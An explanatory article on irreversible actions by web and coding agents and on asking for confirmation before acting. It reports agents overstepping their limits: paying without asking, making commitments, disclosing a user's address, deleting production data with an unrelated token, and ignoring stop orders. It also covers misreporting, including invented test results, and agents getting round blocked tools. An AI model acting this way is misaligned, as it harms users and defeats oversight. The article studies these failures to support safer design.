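# Irreversible actions by web and computer-use agents, and the case for asking before they act

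## What makes an agent's action irreversible?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software for a user, such as filling in web forms, moving files, sending messages or running commands on a cloud service. An agent that works in a browser is called a web agent. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out the clicks and keystrokes. A user can read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes, and nothing outside the conversation has changed, but an agent that misunderstands the same request may already have bought the wrong thing.

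An irreversible action is one whose effect the user cannot undo, or can undo only with significant expense or effort, within a time limit, or with another party's consent. The definition is deliberately broad because few actions on a computer are completely permanent, but many take money or a week of correspondence to reverse.

### How the agent acts

An agent works in a loop. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes one version, in which a program sends the model a task in plain language and the model replies with one or more actions from a short list: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, or take a screenshot. The program carries out the actions in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Command-line agents follow the same loop, but the model receives the text output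 of each command instead of a screenshot.

The program around the model is called the harness. OpenAI compares it to the hands on the keyboard and mouse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the word for everything between the model's output and the outside world, including permissions, logs, checks and means of recovery. The model only produces a description of an action. No file disappears and no money moves until the harness carries out the action, so designers can also use the harness to hold an action back.

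*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that present-day agents mostly choose each action from what is on the screen at that moment rather than following a recorded script. Nobody can list in advance the buttons that such an agent will press. If the model returns a batch of three clicks and the last one lands on "Place order", the order goes through on a page that the model predicted but never saw.

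### Reading and changing

Most of an agent's steps only read information. HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, distinguishes requests of this kind from others. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* defines a request method as "safe" if it does not alter the state of the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, but DELETE is not. A badly built site can still delete a record when someone opens a link, because the distinction describes what a request means and does not guarantee what the site does with it. The HTTP standard, as quoted by the software consultancy thoughtbot, calls safe methods "essentially read-only" but allows that a site may attach side effects to them, even harmful ones.

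The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard through which outside services offer tools to agents, has a similar set of labels. A service can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, as safe to repeat, or as reaching outside its own closed domain. Where a label is missing, software should assume the riskier answer. The labels are only hints, so a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. They also don't show whether a user can recover what a tool deletes. A tool that moves a file to the bin and a tool that wipes it from the disk can both be marked "destructive", though the user can get the file back only from the bin.

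An agent that works with mouse and keyboard does not get even these hints. When it clicks, the harness receives only a pair of coordinates. OpenAI's guide treats typing sensitive data into a web form as sending it, even though the user can still clear the field. This rule is sensible because a page's scripts can read the field before anyone submits the form.

### Four questions about a change

Once an action does change something, its reversibility depends on whether the user can undo the effect, how much money or effort that takes, how long it remains possible, and whose consent it needs. Shi and DiFranzo ask designers for nearly the same list, namely what a person can undo or repair, "by whom, and within what time".

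*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed published answer for ordinary apps. Its taxonomy of the effects of actions on mobile phone screens has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones, and was revised in workshops with 12 experts. The first draft had three grades of reversibility, which the workshop participants found too crude. The final version has five: the user can undo the action in one step; in several steps; only within a time limit; more or less easily depending on the stage a process has reached; or only with outside help. A separate category covers what remains after the action is undone. Everything may return to its initial state, a trace may stay, such as the editing history of a shared document, or the reversal may have consequences of its own.

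*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) takes a more abstract approach, borrowed from database theory. It separates the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which a program often cannot restore. It then sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world. An "idempotent" action has no effect. An action is reversible if another action exactly undoes it, as deleting a newly created file undoes its creation. It is compensable if it cannot be exactly undone but a further action brings about an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays a fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation is prohibitively expensive. The term "idempotent" is unfortunate because it ordinarily means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is also true of deleting a file, even though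 the deletion changes the world.

From these classes the three researchers derive a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact inverse) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

A lower ratio means that a change of mind can cause more trouble. But ρ only counts tools and does not weight them by what is at stake. A shopping agent with nine tools for browsing and filling the cart and one for paying has a seemingly safe ratio of 0.9, even though the payment tool spends money.

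Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and attach a suggested policy to each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the acting party can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
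| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act without authorisation |

The conditions for R1 are stricter than they look. A log of every change may show exactly what the old state was, but it is no use to someone who lacks permission to restore that state. Restoring a complete backup can also do damage. Replacing a shared file with yesterday's copy removes the agent's mistake, but also whatever a colleague has added since.

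*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns classes of reversibility into a score. An action with an exact inverse gets *w*, a weight from the tool's annotation. An action that allows only compensation gets *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* measures what the compensation fails to restore; with *w* = 1 and *l* = 0.2, the score is 0.8. An action that is reversible within some bound, such as a deadline, gets *w* while the bound holds and 0 afterward. An external side effect gets 0. A harness can easily compare this score with a threshold, but the formula has no term for consent, and attempts to undo an action often stall for lack of consent.

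### One purchase, step by step

Suppose that a user asks a web agent to buy a kettle for less than £40.

When the agent scrolls through the search results, the shop may log the visit, but the user has nothing to undo. If the agent puts a kettle in the cart, the user can remove it with one click, free of charge and without asking anybody, until the order is placed.

Placing the order changes the answer to all four questions. The shop now has an instruction to charge a card and send the kettle, and pressing the browser's Back button returns the agent to the cart without cancelling the order. *PrecogUI* (2026) makes this distinction for agents on phones, where Back, Close and Home can recover an earlier screen but do not reverse what has happened outside the app.

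The buyer can cancel for a while, normally in a few minutes, but the deadline depends on when the warehouse processes the order, not on a set time. According to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders*, customers in the United States can cancel an order that has not entered the shipping process, but they need the seller's approval once it is in fulfilment. According to Amazon's British page of the same name, it is then too late to cancel unless Amazon itself is delivering the order. The user does not know when the order will reach this stage, and it may well do so while the user is asleep and the agent is still running.

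After dispatch, the buyer can refuse the parcel or send it back, as Amazon explains to its British customers. A return requires a trip to the post office and perhaps postage, and the buyer is without the money until the refund arrives. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the purchase has moved from R2 towards R3, although the agent has done nothing further. Other purchases do not go through these stages. Amazon's *Cancel an Order* excludes digital purchases such as Kindle books from cancellation in its shopping app, and the buyer of a non-refundable ticket has to rely on the seller's goodwill.

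Strictly speaking, neither the cancellation nor the return undoes anything. A refund is a second payment in the opposite direction. An "Undo" button that restores four steps out of five is worse than no button if the fifth was the payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from agents' errors, argues that before a rollback, an interface should show the user which steps it can restore and mark any effects it cannot remedy automatically.

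### Files and messages

An agent asked to "clear out the old drafts" might move the files to the bin or delete them with a typed command. Files in the bin can be restored with one click, without anyone's permission, until the bin is emptied. Files deleted by a typed command usually bypass the bin. Recovering them depends on whether a backup exists, how old it is and who controls it, or on whether the storage service has a soft delete, which hides data for a fixed period before destroying it.

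The taxonomies disagree about sent emails. Zhai and colleagues count them as compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can still delete the stored message, because the reader may already know what it said. Both have a point, and which view fits depends on the email's content. A correction almost completely repairs a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a salary list sent to the wrong address. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message within a couple of minutes, but that helps only if nobody has read it.

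### The same click on a different page

A designer would struggle to turn these examples into a fixed list of dangerous actions, because the danger usually depends on the circumstances as well as the action. When a visitor without an account clicks a "Buy now" button, it opens a form that asks for an address and a card number, and the visitor can close the tab with nothing lost. When the shop has a customer's card and address on file, the same click can complete the purchase. The model's output and the harness's movement of the pointer are identical in both cases.

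Zhang and colleagues call this dependence statefulness. Their example is a bank login, which may trigger extra security checks when it comes from a foreign country. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of closing a browser tab, after which the browser may restore half-written text from a plain text box but lose it from a richer editor. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) sort web actions into three levels of risk, and for the same reason they judge each action together with the page on which it takes place. A list of forbidden buttons would needlessly stop the visitor without an account, and it would miss the purchase on any site where the button has another name.

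### Before, during and after

A designer can limit the harm before the action runs, while it runs or afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo organize their advice to developers in roughly this way.

Before an agent acts, the harness can restrict what it can reach, for instance by withholding the saved card or allowing only certain sites. The harness can also use a confirmation prompt, which pauses the agent before an action runs so that a person can approve or refuse it. OpenAI's guide advises developers to keep a person involved in purchases, destructive actions and "anything hard to reverse". The timing of the prompt matters too, because a user who is asked after a payment has gone through can no longer prevent it.

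A person or a program can interrupt an action while it runs, which works for long jobs but hardly works for a click on "Send". Someone who watches an agent delete ten thousand emails can stop it after the first two hundred if the harness shows what is happening and has a stop control that takes effect immediately.

After an action has run, a user can try to undo it, seek compensation or complain, and how much these can achieve depends on the answers to the four questions. A buyer who missed the prompt for the kettle can still cancel the order within the cancellation window or use the right of return after that. If a command wipes a folder that nobody backed up, there is no copy to restore, and the command may have finished in less than a second. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the harder an action is to repair, the more checking it justifies before it runs.

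## What costly mistakes have agents made?

The best-described mistakes mostly involve ordinary actions that the user had not asked for. An agent placed an order, answered a message or called a delete function, and the website or service worked as designed. An action beyond what the user's request authorised is an overreach, even if it causes no harm. In several of these cases the agent used something, such as a saved card or a password, that its owner had provided for another purpose.

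### Purchases and promises

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes how he asked Operator, OpenAI's web agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" in February 2025 and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services, and he supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

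Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator then switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his phone alerted him to a card payment of $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price, and the rest was a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks the checkout screen probably hid some of the fees. The eggs arrived, and he mentions no refund.

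OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, such as a purchase, but Operator did not ask in this case. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". OpenAI also said it had begun to tighten the confirmation requirements and improve the detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask.

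In this statement, OpenAI admits the mistake more than it explains it, although the word "occasionally" suggests that the company knew of other cases. Ambiguity may have contributed, because Fowler's remark about checking the final price sent the agent towards a checkout page, where a single click can place an order. But he had only asked it to find eggs, and even permission to fill a cart would not have authorized it to pay.

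An agent can also commit its user to a payment without using a card. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, describes how the agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), against Heyneman's original instructions.

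Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He negotiated his way out of most of the commitment, but still paid nearly €4,000 to attend. It is unclear how much of that he would have spent without the agent's promise.

The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation platform. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. A request to secure a speaking slot without paying for one would fit that explanation if every available slot cost money. Neither news report includes Heyneman's prompt, so readers cannot check this. According to The Star, Lee advises letting an agent draft any number of emails but preventing it from sending one without checking first. He also told CBS News that his company does not yet recommend using agents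 for shopping.

There is weaker evidence for other stories of unwanted purchases, such as the unverified reports that an agent bought courses while running OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own machines.

### The keyboard sale

Meta released Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in September 2026. Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. He was selling a computer keyboard. Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) quotes him saying he went into the experiment "like a guinea pig".

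Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. He says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language column that draws on the Guardian's reporting. Muse accepted a buyer's low offer, sent him the address and arranged an evening pickup. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that the buyer drove for half an hour and messaged from outside the building. At 9:27 pm Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left after waiting for about 20 minutes. An hour later Muse sent him an excuse in Robb's name.

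Robb didn't hear about any of it until then, when Muse told him. He told it to check with him before agreeing to another pickup. He also told it to stop giving out his address, and asked some friends to test whether it would obey. According to Politis, Muse gave the address to five more people.

According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, Meta says that Muse asks permission for sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. But SiliconANGLE describes a check that notifies the user only if it finds no policy under which the user has already authorised the action. Such a policy is a standing rule, a decision the user makes in advance for a whole kind of action.

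This design likely explains what happened. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb thought a standing message setting let Muse arrange the visit. If the check treated his approval of automatic replies as permission for any reply to a buyer, a message containing his home address would pass as easily as one confirming the colour of the keyboard. Muse gave Robb a similar explanation, saying it had wrongly combined his approval of replies with the pickup address he had entered.

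Meta has not confirmed this. David Singleton, a senior executive at its AI lab, said that he had contacted Robb, and that in similar reports the company had examined earlier, Muse had followed direct instructions and properly asked for permission. Robb insists that this did not happen in his case. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a person can approve automatic replies in general without foreseeing what a particular one will say.

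Only the buyer may have lost money, since he paid for the drive. He and Robb later made peace, but an apology could not undo the disclosure of Robb's address to a stranger. Robb told his followers that he was lucky to live in an apartment building with security.

### Databases and inboxes

Many of the largest reported losses come from software development, where people give agents a command line and, often without realising it, access to live systems.

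PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

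The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent deleted it in nine seconds with a single request to Railway containing the command "volumeDelete".

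Several safeguards existed, but none stopped that request from deleting the data. Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules warned against destructive actions, but they were only text and could not block a command. Railway's dashboard asked for confirmation before deleting a volume and then kept the deleted volume for 48 hours, but its API, the interface for programs, did neither. The agent used the API and so bypassed both safeguards, apparently without trying to.

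An ordinary confirmation prompt might not have saved the database either, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A developer who saw that request during a task on the test system could easily have mistaken the volume for a test volume too.

The accounts of the damage conflict, mainly because they were written at different times. Crane published his more than 30 hours after the deletion. At that point Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything, the volume's backups had disappeared with it, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old copy. It was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

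On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his message and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, giving the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer was "back up with all their data". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also records the recovery. PocketOS therefore got its database back, including the reservations, after about three days, though it had lost the weekend.

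Abdelwahab explains that Crane had believed otherwise because the agent's request made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the screen. He says Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and says that this token had the broadest. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

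Other Railway customers could not have counted on such a rescue. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion applied only to the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS case, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

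In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 similarly mistook a developer's live environment for the test one and destroyed the database, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian-language news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. This loss was more lasting because backups restored only part of the data. Antipov uses the case to show the harm that unlimited permissions can cause. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release.

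Abdelwahab suggests why this mistake recurs. People on a team know that "staging" and "production" mean different things, but an API may treat them alike, and an agent may have no other information about what depends on the volume. He also says that a person who notices a mistake will usually stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make the damage worse. He works for the company whose API ran the deletion, so he has a reason to focus on the agent, but his first point fits both database cases.

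Expertise does not seem to be much protection. Summer Yue works on making AI systems do what people intend, as the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to organise her email, and it began deleting messages by the thousands, The Star reports. She had to scramble to stop it, and called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. Her request was an everyday one, and the agent could delete the messages with only access to her mailbox, without a stolen token or an obscure command.

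Explicit orders to stop do not always work either. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. It had deleted files and terminated processes in Plan Mode, which Cursor advertises as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged "a critical bug" in how the software enforced that limit. Crane was relaying this case second-hand and was angry with Cursor at the time. In his own case, at PocketOS, no enforced check covered the deletion, whereas here the check existed but had a bug.

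### What 290 reports have in common

Individual stories cannot show which of these faults is typical. The largest systematic collection, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI coding agents misusing their access to files. Its findings therefore concern developers and other people who run such agents on their own machines, and do not cover purchases or messages.

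Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where developers file complaints about software as "issues". The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), an American register of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They then sorted the reports into three groups. A little over half (158) described accidents or attacks with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated ways of attacking an agent, and 83 described weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

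To find causes, the researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined their definitions. A report could have several causes, so the counts below add up to more than 290.

| Source of the failure | Reports | Forms it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), attacker's instructions followed (21) |
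| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

The model's most common failure was doing something other than what the user wanted. One agent deleted files it was supposed to archive. Another was told to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the code in the project. Some errors were as small as missing quotation marks. An agent tried to remove a file named "~", but on many systems an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

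In 28 reports, the user's instruction had dropped out of the agent's context. When a session grows long, the harness condenses earlier text to make room and may drop a rule the user typed at the beginning. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve this problem, because the model cannot follow a rule it no longer receives. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction it did have.

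The harness contributed to more reports than the model did. In a typical failure, the harness blocks its own delete tool, but the agent types a delete command into the command line, where the block does not apply. Filters on typed commands help only partly, because a program can delete a file in many ways and a filter that looks for one command will miss the others. Strict rules also caused trouble. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

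The 105 reports in the last row bear most directly on confirmation prompts, but in 80 of them the user had let actions run without approving each one, sometimes by turning on what developers call "YOLO mode", which allows everything. Nobody was reviewing the harmful action in those 80 cases, so they are not examples of a confirmation prompt failing to catch it. Zhong and colleagues say users choose this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Answering that many leads to what they call approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as the number grows.

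In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, when a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, it displayed a dense script of chained commands for approval. Short commands can be just as opaque. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file, so a user can review the prompt without learning what the command will do.

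Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The reports fit that conclusion but cannot establish it, because they include only users who ran into trouble. Someone who turned off the prompts out of impatience on the first day and later ran into trouble would also be among the 80.

The analysis of consequences covers 207 reports of incidents and demonstrated attacks. Agents overwrote files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. These percentages are shares of public reports, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to cause such harm.

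Among cases whose reports made the outcome clear, 40% were unrecoverable, with a total loss of data in 23% and a partial loss in 17%. Another 31% were easy to repair, for instance by restoring an earlier version of the code with a command. The remaining 29% took substantial effort, such as rebuilding from backups. The PocketOS case would probably belong in that last group, although it falls outside the study period and involved a cloud database.

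Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases in which this was known, and only later in 10%. A missing piece of code may not be obvious, particularly if the error messages disappear with it. In the remaining cases, which typically involved secrets that leaked silently, the affected user never found out and security researchers reported the problem.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

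We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because nobody has published how many tasks the agents carried out or how many risky actions they took. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents have millions of users and that a single session may run to hundreds of steps, so 290 reports in about two years could reflect a very rare problem or a common one that few people write up. Politis, citing the Guardian, gives 3 million downloads for Muse. Robb's experience proves that the agent can give away an address, but we can't tell from it how often this happens to sellers.

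The same gap makes it impossible to rank products by safety. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in 97 of the 290 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28. That difference may reflect how safe the products are, but it may also reflect how many people use each one, how much freedom they give it, and where they complain.

People also have more reason to report some mistakes than others. A developer who loses a project has a public place to file a complaint, and a founder whose company is in crisis may write a long post to get the provider's attention. A shopper who receives the wrong kettle will probably just send it back. Even the consumer cases here hardly involve typical consumers. Fowler and Robb were trying out new technology for an audience, and Heyneman runs a technology startup. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, which records the egg purchase, relies solely on Fowler's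 column. The keyboard sale received far more coverage, but the articles largely retell one man's account and reuse his screenshots, so they add little independent confirmation.

Successful checks are even harder to see. If an agent proposes to delete a database and its user clicks "No", the user has little reason to tell anyone. Collections of accidents therefore contain almost every kind of failed confirmation prompt and very few that worked. They can show how a safeguard fails, but not what share of bad actions it stops, so nobody can say how many of the 80 automatically approved cases a prompt would have prevented.

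Agents' explanations of their own mistakes need particular caution. After the agent deleted the database at PocketOS, Crane asked it why. It listed the rules it had violated and said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". But a model generates such an answer as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. That conversation included the deletion, a set of rules and a demand for an explanation, so a contrite list of broken rules was a likely reply whatever had caused the deletion.

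The reply does not fit the rules very well. One rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume plainly violates the spirit of that rule, but it is not a git command. Taken at face value, the confession implies that the model knew a clear prohibition and broke it, but the written rule may not have covered the case.

Agents are often wrong about simple facts as well as their reasons. Operator misreported the price of the eggs. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent reported no problems right after erasing a file. In another 11%, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results or made-up recovery steps. The researchers call this lying, although a false statement alone does not show an intention to deceive.

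An agent's explanation can still be useful as a lead. An investigator could use the list of commands the PocketOS agent ran to test the claim that it never checked which environment the volume belonged to. Muse's statement that it had combined two permissions could be tested the same way. Mint points out that Robb's screenshots do not show why the agent released the address, and that finding out would take a log or an explanation from Meta.

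## How often do agents act when they should have asked?

Incident reports cannot supply a failure rate, so researchers run agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks in a simulated environment, and count the runs that go wrong. But the result depends on which tasks the researchers chose, and most of them chose tasks that encourage overreach.

### Overreach in tasks built from real cases

The most recent large test is AuthorizationBench, from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instruction. They turned each case into a task, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation to produce another 242. Only 32 of the 286 tasks concern software development. The rest cover areas such as shopping, travel, finance, office work and personal life, so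 the results are relevant to ordinary consumers as well as developers.

Each task comes with an instruction, a description of what counts as completing it, and a list of one or more actions that the instruction does not authorise. The overreach rate is then simple to define:

overreach rate = runs in which the agent took at least one listed action ÷ all runs

This rate does not depend on whether the agent finished the task or caused any harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. An agent found the right fix, but it also posted sensitive code in a reply from the user's account. A test that scored only the answer would have counted that run as a success.

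Nothing in the simulated environment blocked the unauthorised action, and the researchers checked that an agent could complete each task without it. The agent could contact the user at any time. Another model played the user and followed something close to a script. It agreed to proposals within the task, refused the listed actions and answered questions, but never volunteered a warning.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Across these 24 configurations, agents overreached in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness.

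Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but this holds only for tasks like theirs. Every task is based on a real case of an agent overreaching and puts some pressure on the agent to do the same. In 118 of the tasks, that pressure is a malicious instruction or a forged permission. Someone who asks an agent to compare train times probably faces a much smaller risk.

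In other respects, 19.2% may be too low. The judge, which was also a model, checked only for the listed actions, so it did not count any other overreach. Runs were also limited to 35 turns and five minutes, which excludes overnight tasks. The judging seems sound, since a person who labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 97.

A single good run is also weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a task. Agents attempted 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. They overreached in at least one of the three attempts in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration.

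### What made overreach more likely

The most surprising result is that agents overreached more often when they met an ordinary difficulty than when they met a malicious instruction. Across 87 pairs of tasks that were otherwise alike, they overreached in 23.5% of runs with the ordinary difficulty and 17.6% with the malicious instruction. The ordinary difficulties included a vague request, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user had asked about, and an approved procedure that took more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. Another was a standing setting that conflicted with the current instruction, as Matt Robb's approval of automatic replies may have done in the keyboard sale.

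Developers train models specifically to resist planted instructions, which may explain the gap. An urgent item in somebody's inbox does not look like an attack, so this training may not help with it.

Higher stakes made little difference to how often agents overreached. In another 91 pairs, the unauthorised action caused direct harm, such as lost money or destroyed data, in one version and no harm in the other. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs with the harmful version and 20.8% with the harmless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action would cause harm. Users therefore cannot assume that an agent that takes harmless unauthorised actions will avoid harmful ones.

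More reasoning did not help overall either. The average rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect differed by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Longer reasoning can lead a model to notice a limit or to justify crossing it, but the experiment does not show which happened in either model.

How often an agent completed its tasks did not predict how often it overreached. Among the configurations that completed 93% to 97% of their tasks, overreach covered the whole range from 10.5% to 26.6%. In 106 runs, agents overreached and also failed to complete the task. In one of these, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and then ran out of steps.

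### Does asking prevent overreach?

Agents asked the user something before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Those runs had less overreach than the rest, and this held for each of the four models.

| Model | Runs in which it asked before completion | Overreach when it asked | Overreach when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.6% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
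| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.3% | 2.1% | 21.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 30.0% | 18.4% | 25.9% |
| All | 31.8% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Overreach was a third less common in runs where the agent asked a question, but asking may not be the reason, because the agents chose when to ask. They may ask mostly when a request has an obvious gap, and they may also be less likely to overreach on such tasks. Asking was still associated with 40% lower odds of overreach after the statistical analysis adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the area of life, but the analysis did not adjust for differences between tasks within an area. Testing whether the questions themselves helped would require making agents ask in a random half of the runs of each task.

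In 313 runs, the agent both asked a question and overreached. In 214 of these, it asked only after the first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it. In the other 99, it asked something beforehand, though the question may not have been about the unauthorised action.

This suggests that asking in time could help more than the comparison of 14.0% with 21.6% implies. But dropping the late questions from the count would not test this fairly, because an agent that overreaches on its first step never has a chance to ask beforehand. Asking may also help less in practice than it did here, because the simulated user always answered and had instructions to refuse every listed action. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit.

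### Acting first and noticing later

AuthorizationBench does not penalise needless questions or refusals unless they keep the agent from finishing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does penalise them. The test has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the request is clear and the agent should carry it out. In the other, the researchers changed one detail of the request, the tools or the environment so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, they might remove a necessary piece of information or make two records contradict each other.

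An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both halves correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. On tasks that change something, scoring uses both a program that checks whether the agent took the critical action and a model that classifies whether its final reply was a refusal or a request for clarification.

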